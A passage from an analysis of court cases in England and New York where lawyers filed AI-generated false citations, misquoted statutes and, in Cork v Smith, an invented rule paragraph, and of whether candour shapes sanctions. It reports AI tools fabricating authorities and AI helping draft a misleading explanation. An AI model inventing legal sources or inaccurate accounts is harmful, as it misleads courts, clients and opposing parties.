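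In the second case, *Munir*, a solicitor's firm cited four authorities that did not exist as cited or did not support its argument. Judge Blundell spotted them, and one was a garbled reference to one of his own decisions. The solicitor blamed a part-time trainee who had used an outdated precedent, blogs and notes, and said that his mother's illness had disrupted his supervision. The trainee was revealed at the hearing to be his brother. The medical evidence did not cover the months when the firm prepared the claim, and the case was missing from the spreadsheet he had offered to show who worked on it. The tribunal referred the solicitor to the SRA.

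The tribunal has since changed its claim form for judicial review. A lawyer must now sign a statement that every authority cited in the form and its attachments exists, can be found at the citation given and supports the point made. A similar certificate might have stopped Pinsent Masons' first letter, although the tribunal's version would not cover a letter sent after the claim.

In the Bournemouth family case, *Re A, B, C, D* (Howard, 2026), a woman had offered to care for a friend's children. The recorder, Howard, could not find some of the cases in her written argument, and thought that other cases and some statutory provisions did not support what she had written. The other parties' lawyers checked and agreed that four of the citations or propositions were wrong. She admitted using a public AI tool, apologised at the hearing and later reported herself to the Bar Standards Board, which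 regulates barristers. Howard still named her in the published judgment.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which also acts for foreign authorities in extradition cases, cited two decisions that do not exist in an appeal about extradition to Romania. Its document was dated 3 June 2025, three days before the judgment in *Ayinde*, and a junior barrister repeated the citations in another document nine days later. The appellants' lawyers could not find the cases and complained by letter in February 2026. The CPS apologised the next day. In March it told the court that the citations had probably come from AI and that the reviewing lawyer had failed to check them. Managers had checked 78 of the same lawyer's other cases and found no similar problem.

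In its March letter, the CPS wrongly told the court that its barristers had not noticed the error until the appellants raised it. The junior barrister had reported it to the CPS shortly before then. The CPS's written argument of 2 February had also left out the two cases without telling the court that they were false. The CPS corrected its letter in June and apologised again. The judge in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* accepted the apology and imposed no sanction, but described the episode in a postscript to the judgment.

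The closest match to Pinsent Masons in size and resources is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, and that opposing lawyers raised the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge on 18 April that he had learned of the problem on the evening of 16 April (*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

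Dietderich admitted that AI had hallucinated some of the material, that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy, and that its separate check of citations had missed the errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) reported that the letter listed roughly 40 corrections across several documents, some of which fixed ordinary human mistakes. The firm had two compulsory training modules and a manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich sent his letter three days after Pinsent Masons sent its second letter, which did not mention AI.

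### What is unusual about *Cork v Smith*

False legislation is less common in these cases than false case law, but Pinsent Masons was not alone in citing it. Sullivan & Cromwell misquoted a statute, and Howard found statutory provisions that did not support the argument. *Cork v Smith* stands out because the AI tool made up an entire paragraph of a rule, with its own lettered examples, and gave it the number of a real one.

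The source of the error was also different, because Lawyer A used a program that the firm itself was piloting. The woman in Bournemouth used a public tool, and the immigration adviser thought he had used Google. The Upper Tribunal has told supervisors to warn their staff about "non-specialist" AI, which reflects the earlier pattern Mason described, of individuals using AI with little oversight. It is not publicly known whether Pinsent Masons' tool was a specialist legal product, but a warning confined to public chatbots could have led Lawyer A to think the firm's own tool was safe.

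Nobody opposed the application in *Cork v Smith*, so only the judge was likely to catch the error. Opponents caught the false citations in the extradition appeal and the New York bankruptcy, but they are not a dependable safeguard. In *Munir*, the Home Office complained that the solicitor's grounds were misleading, but those complaints did not prompt the judge's concern about the four authorities. In the extradition appeal, the false cases got through the stage where the court decides whether an appeal can go ahead, and the other side took eight months to challenge them.

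The most valuable difference is that Pinsent Masons' AI tool, then in a pilot, stored the conversation that produced the false rule, so there is evidence of how the error happened. In the other three cases, an outsider cannot tell what the user asked or whether the tool advised checking the answer. The immigration adviser had only his browsing history and a guess to go on. The solicitor in *Munir* said that he had found the faulty precedent and deleted it. The CPS could say only that AI was the likely source.

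Misleading explanations are not unusual. The adviser in *UK* gave a wrong answer at first, the tribunal in *Munir* did not trust the solicitor's account, and the CPS had to correct its letter. More unusually, AI helped to write the explanation in *Cork v Smith* as well as the original error. Mullen thought that the court's email of 14 April should have alerted Samantha Poulton to the risk that Lawyer A had used AI, even though the email did not mention AI. A direct question might have helped, although the adviser in *UK* answered one wrongly.

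### Does candour decide the sanction?

Mullen's remark that a frank reply and an apology might have ended the matter suggests that sanctions depend more on how lawyers behave afterwards than on the original error. *Flycatcher*, an American case, supports this. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing lawyers complained of 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations. The court ordered the lawyer responsible to explain why it should not impose sanctions, but his answer and a new brief both contained more false citations. He also argued that "only" 14 of the 60 cases he cited were hallucinations. The court found bad faith and struck out the offending documents. Doughty Street Chambers describes the outcome as "terminal sanctions", which are penalties that decide the case against the side at fault.

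The two explanations are hard to separate in *Flycatcher*, however, because the lawyer was evasive and also kept repeating the original mistake. A court might have punished the repetition severely even if he had been frank about it.

*Munir* gives the claim weaker support. Lindsley and colleagues wrote that their concerns about the solicitor's evidence strengthened the case for referring him to the SRA, but they thought the false citations and the failure to supervise already made a referral necessary. They would also have referred the adviser in *UK*, who had apologised and admitted that he could not explain the citation, if he had not reported himself first.

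The panel also thought that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more to blame than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, because the supervisor also fails the junior. Mullen did not mention this view. He criticised Lawyer A most severely but admonished the supervisors by name, so his doubts about Lawyer A's honesty affected his criticism more than they affected the immediate penalty.

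The Bournemouth case complicates the claim, because Howard named the woman even though she had apologised immediately, admitted using AI and reported herself. Her later submissions defended her right to use an AI tool, which nobody had disputed. He thought they avoided the real problem, which was that she had not checked the tool's output. He was also concerned that she might offer legal services to the public again. Her early admission counted for less than whether she understood her mistake and whether future clients needed to know about it.

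A litigant's position also matters. The Law Gazette reported on a mother who represented herself and cited non-existent authorities in a family case that reached the Court of Appeal. She accepted that she had used AI. Lord Justice Baker found it understandable that people without lawyers use it, and cleared her of any intention to mislead. Howard relied on that decision and applied the same duty to the woman in Bournemouth, but that woman's legal training and paid work gave him a reason to name her that would not have applied to the mother.

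The CPS cases are the hardest to reconcile with the claim. In the extradition appeal, the CPS first dropped the false authorities without explanation, then gave the court an inaccurate account of who had noticed them. The judge did not admonish or refer anyone. One possible reason is that the CPS admitted the most important fact, that the cases did not exist, within days and volunteered that AI was the probable source. Pinsent Masons admitted that its quotation was not in the rules but invented a reason for it. If this difference explains the outcome, courts may be more willing to forgive an incomplete explanation than a false one.

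That does not account for a second CPS case, which Rose (2026) reported in November in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. A senior prosecutor's written reasons for continuing to prosecute a child referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed 2024 decision that does not exist. She said in a witness statement that she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision, but the child's lawyers argued that it did not contain the principles she had drawn from it. The judges called the matter "unsatisfactory", held that it made no difference to the outcome and did not indicate any further action. They did not explain how the citation came about, so AI may not have been involved. The case is also a weak test of what courts do about poor explanations, because the judges were deciding whether the prosecution was lawful, not whether to discipline the prosecutor.

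The original error is often enough for a lawyer to be referred to the regulator, as *Ayinde* had indicated. Candour seems to have more effect on how a judge describes the lawyer's conduct and whether the court goes further than a referral.

A handful of prominent cases cannot settle the question, partly because the lawyers who made the worst errors may also have given the worst explanations. A lawyer who has cited a dozen false cases has more to hide than one who has cited a single false case. A better test would be to record how many false authorities each lawyer in Charlotin's database cited, how soon and how accurately they explained them, and what the court did. Researchers could then compare lawyers who made similar errors but responded differently. Lee's collection has too few lawyers for this, and the American cases that dominate Charlotin's database may not be a good guide to how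 English judges behave.
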